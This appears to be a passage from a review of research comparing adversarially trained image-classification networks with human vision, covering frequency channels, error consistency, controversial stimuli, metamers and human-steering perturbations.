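Subramanian and colleagues similarly reconcile their results with Li and colleagues', saying that the network channel is centred in a low-frequency band and widens with adversarial training. But the centres in the table are around 30 cycles, not far below their own estimate for people, and they don't fall steadily as the budget grows. The channel's lower edge shows the agreement between the two studies better than its centre does.

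Masking also measures how sensitive a network is to noise in each frequency band, rather than how much it uses that band. A robust network could get most of its evidence from low frequencies and still fail when noise covers the high ones. This would also fit the poor performance of Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with random noise.

### Do channel properties explain shape bias and robustness?

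In the final version of their paper, Subramanian and colleagues report that three properties of the channel (its width, its centre and its peak sensitivity to noise) together explain 51% of the variation in shape bias among networks. They also explain 66% of the variation in resistance to attack among the adversarially trained networks. The abstract of an earlier version gives 53% and 74%, but its main text matches the final figures.

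Across many kinds of network, narrower channels correlate with a stronger shape bias, and width alone explains 29% of the variation. Adversarial training breaks this pattern because it raises shape bias while widening the channel. A network can therefore become more humanlike in its shape bias but less humanlike in its channel width.

The 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from at most ten networks. Three unrelated random properties would, on average, explain a third of the variation across ten networks and half across seven. The result also depends on the attack. The main analysis used a very large ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. Under a more usual budget of 4/255, channel width no longer correlated significantly with robustness in these networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the weaker attack failed to separate the networks because even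 light adversarial training was enough to resist it.

They also suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing 30% or 50% of the training pictures with copies in which they scrambled the phase of all frequencies outside the human channel, which they took to be 28 to 56 cycles. The resulting networks were less resistant to attack than the baseline, and those trained with the larger share of altered pictures were the least resistant. This counts against the suggestion, though not decisively. Shao and colleagues confirmed from the spectra of attacks that the networks relied more on the chosen band, but a critical band masking test would be needed to show that their channels had become as narrow as people's.

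The brain also responds to frequencies outside the narrow channel. In the 2026 study, Subramanian and colleagues scanned ten people's brains while they looked at noise and at noisy pictures. Noise alone activated the first visual area of the cortex over a range of about two octaves, and a later area involved in recognising objects over about five. But in every area, only noise within a range of about two octaves made it hard to identify the picture from brain activity. The later areas could therefore respond to noise without losing information about the object. The team suggests that adversarially trained networks instead become robust by suppressing noise altogether, but did not test any networks in the study.

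### Do they make the same mistakes?

Adversarial training makes a network's errors somewhat more like people's. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each network with each person in the model-vs-human benchmark and averaged the error consistency. The values in the table are percentages. The robust models were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Model | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ |
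|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.6 | 22.8 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 19.2 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| XCiT-S12 | 19.5 | not tested | 24.1 |
| XCiT-M12 | not tested | not tested | 24.8 |
| XCiT-L12 | not tested | not tested | 22.7 |

Error consistency with people was 4 to 7 points higher after adversarial training in every network that had a standard version for comparison. Wolff and colleagues report an average of 43 between people, so ResNet-50's gap to that average shrank by about a quarter. OpenCLIP scores 28 on unaltered benchmark pictures without adversarial training, though it is much larger and was trained on far more data.

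Better shape recognition on cue-conflict images can't account for much of the gain in error consistency. Earlier work measured error consistency on those images at 6.8 between a standard ResNet-50 and people, and at 33.1 between one person and another. Closing that gap completely would have raised the average over all 17 image sets by only about 1.5 points. ResNet-50 gained 6 points or more with adversarial training, so its errors must have become more humanlike on other sets too.

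However, the robust networks don't agree with people on many more pictures in total. The standard ResNet-50 and people were both right or both wrong on 65.4% of pictures, compared with 66.3% and 66.7% for the two robust versions. For ResNet-18, this raw agreement fell slightly while error consistency rose, so the agreement expected from accuracy alone must have fallen. This happened because adversarial training changed the networks' accuracy on many sets.

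Low accuracy also limits error consistency. On edge drawings, where the robust ResNet-50 is more than 60 points less accurate than people, the highest possible error consistency is about 10. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from how often the network fails rather than which images it gets wrong. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap, because the robust XCiT-L12 has the highest average accuracy of the robust models in the table, 63.4%, but a lower error consistency than the two smaller XCiTs.

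### Pictures that split robust models

A model and a person may give the same answers on ordinary photographs while using different strategies. Controversial stimuli, which are pictures that two models classify differently, can expose such differences. When a person classifies one of these pictures, at most one of the two models can match the person's answer.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four robust ImageNet networks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. An earlier attempt with simpler pictures had changed pixels directly, and pitting robust models against each other often produced images that people couldn't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead searched among the pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, can produce:

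1. Choose two networks and two of eight classes, for example "lion" for one network and "garbage truck" for the other.
2. Give the generator 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two classes, which it turns into a picture.
3. Score the picture by the probability that each network gives to its assigned class.
4. Use a search algorithm to adjust the random numbers and the mixture, testing 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds.
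5. Repeat the search from eight starting points and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

If f and g are the two networks and A and B their assigned classes, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log f(A\mid x) - \log g(B\mid x)$$

which approaches zero only when both networks are almost certain of their different answers. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each saw 168 of them, with no time limit, and chose between the two classes. Ten people judged each picture.

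On images designed to make it disagree with another model, each network matched people's answers about half the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

| Predictor | Share of individual answers predicted |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The networks often disagreed with people even on pictures that people found unambiguous. When all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer among other people matched at least 92.6%.

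A second score gave more weight to confident answers from both people and networks. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 0.102, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks' confidence therefore gave a little information about people's answers, even though the networks' choices alone gave none.

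### What choosing pictures for disagreement does to the scores

Because of the design, the average score across the six pairs had to be 50%, even if the networks used mostly the same cues as people. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and their scores had to add up to 100%.

The individual scores could have been very different, though. A network that shared people's category boundaries would have matched most of their answers when compared with another network, pushing the others below 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with a realistic amount of variation between individuals. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures that set it against another network. If one of the real networks had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%. None of the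 real networks stood out in this way. Within the six pairs, each network matched between 42.1% and 57.9% of answers, and no pair differed significantly from an even split.

The scores also don't measure how often robust models and people disagree on ordinary pictures, because the search looked specifically for disagreement. They can't show whether adversarial training helped either, since the experiment had no standard models. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), the earlier work with handwritten digits and small photographs, did compare robust models with standard ones. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust model in that comparison. Robust models can therefore be closer to people than standard models are and still have very different boundaries from people's.

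Networks agreed with people more often on pictures they had not been used to make. Each of the four networks matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers on pictures built to make the other three disagree. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models, which averaged 67.3% (range 60.7% to 73.2%). Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these 17 models were, on average, a little over half as far above chance as another person would be. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of seeing these pictures.

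The 14-point gap between models and people is better evidence of a general difference than the scores near 50%, but selection probably affects it too. The search chose pictures on which robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and the 17 models have similar architectures and training to the four used in the search. Pictures that exploit a weakness of one Swin transformer may well cause errors in another. Nobody searched for pictures on which two particular people disagree, though such pictures would presumably lower human agreement. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have similar individual weaknesses, which are hard to find experimentally.

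Among the 17 models, those more robust to attack were not significantly closer to people. All 17 were already robust, with accuracies from 42% to 64% under a 100-step attack, so this comparison doesn't show whether making a standard model robust brings it closer to people.

### Metamers and perturbations that people can see

Two studies from 2023 give better evidence that robust models share cues with people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers, which are pictures that produce the same responses as a natural photograph at a chosen layer of a network. A program makes each one by starting with noise and adjusting the pixels until the responses match. The finished picture may look nothing like the photograph, because the program can change anything that doesn't affect that layer's responses.

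If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. However, metamers from the late layers of standard networks were often completely unrecognisable. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the discrepancy. This suggests that a robust network retains more of the cues people use, but it still ignores some differences that are obvious to a person.

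Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, used networks to compute small perturbations that should change a picture's class, then asked people what they saw. Perturbations from standard networks had little effect on people's answers. Perturbations from robust networks, within the same size limits, often changed them and could even steer people toward a chosen class. This is direct evidence that some of the features a robust network responds to also influence people, at least near ordinary photographs, because the experimenters changed those features and observed the effect on people's answers.

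Both results are compatible with the scores near 50% on controversial stimuli, because a model can share one cue with people and have others of its own. Suppose every observer adds a shared cue to a private one and answers "lion" if the total is positive or "truck" if it is negative. A search looks for images on which models A and B disagree, without using model C. The private cues of model C and the person stay at zero because the search doesn't affect them.

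| | Shared cue | A's private cue | B's private cue | Model A | Model B | Model C | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | lion | truck | lion | lion |
| Picture 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | lion | truck | truck | truck |

Models A and B both use the shared cue, but each matches the person on only one of the two pictures, or 50%. Model C matches on both. The real models that took no part scored about 67%, as we would expect if their private cues also varied. An attack on model A could still change the person's answer if it changed the shared cue enough. The study of metamers also found something like private cues. How well people recognised one network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks recognised them, which suggests that each network ignores some things that people and other networks do not.

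The experiments also use different kinds of pictures. Gaziv and colleagues made small changes to natural photographs, and adversarial training directly controls a network's answers to pictures like these. The generated pictures can be far from any photograph, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network where one category ends and another begins among them. People still classify most of the generated pictures consistently, so they must rely on something that the robust models lack or weigh differently.
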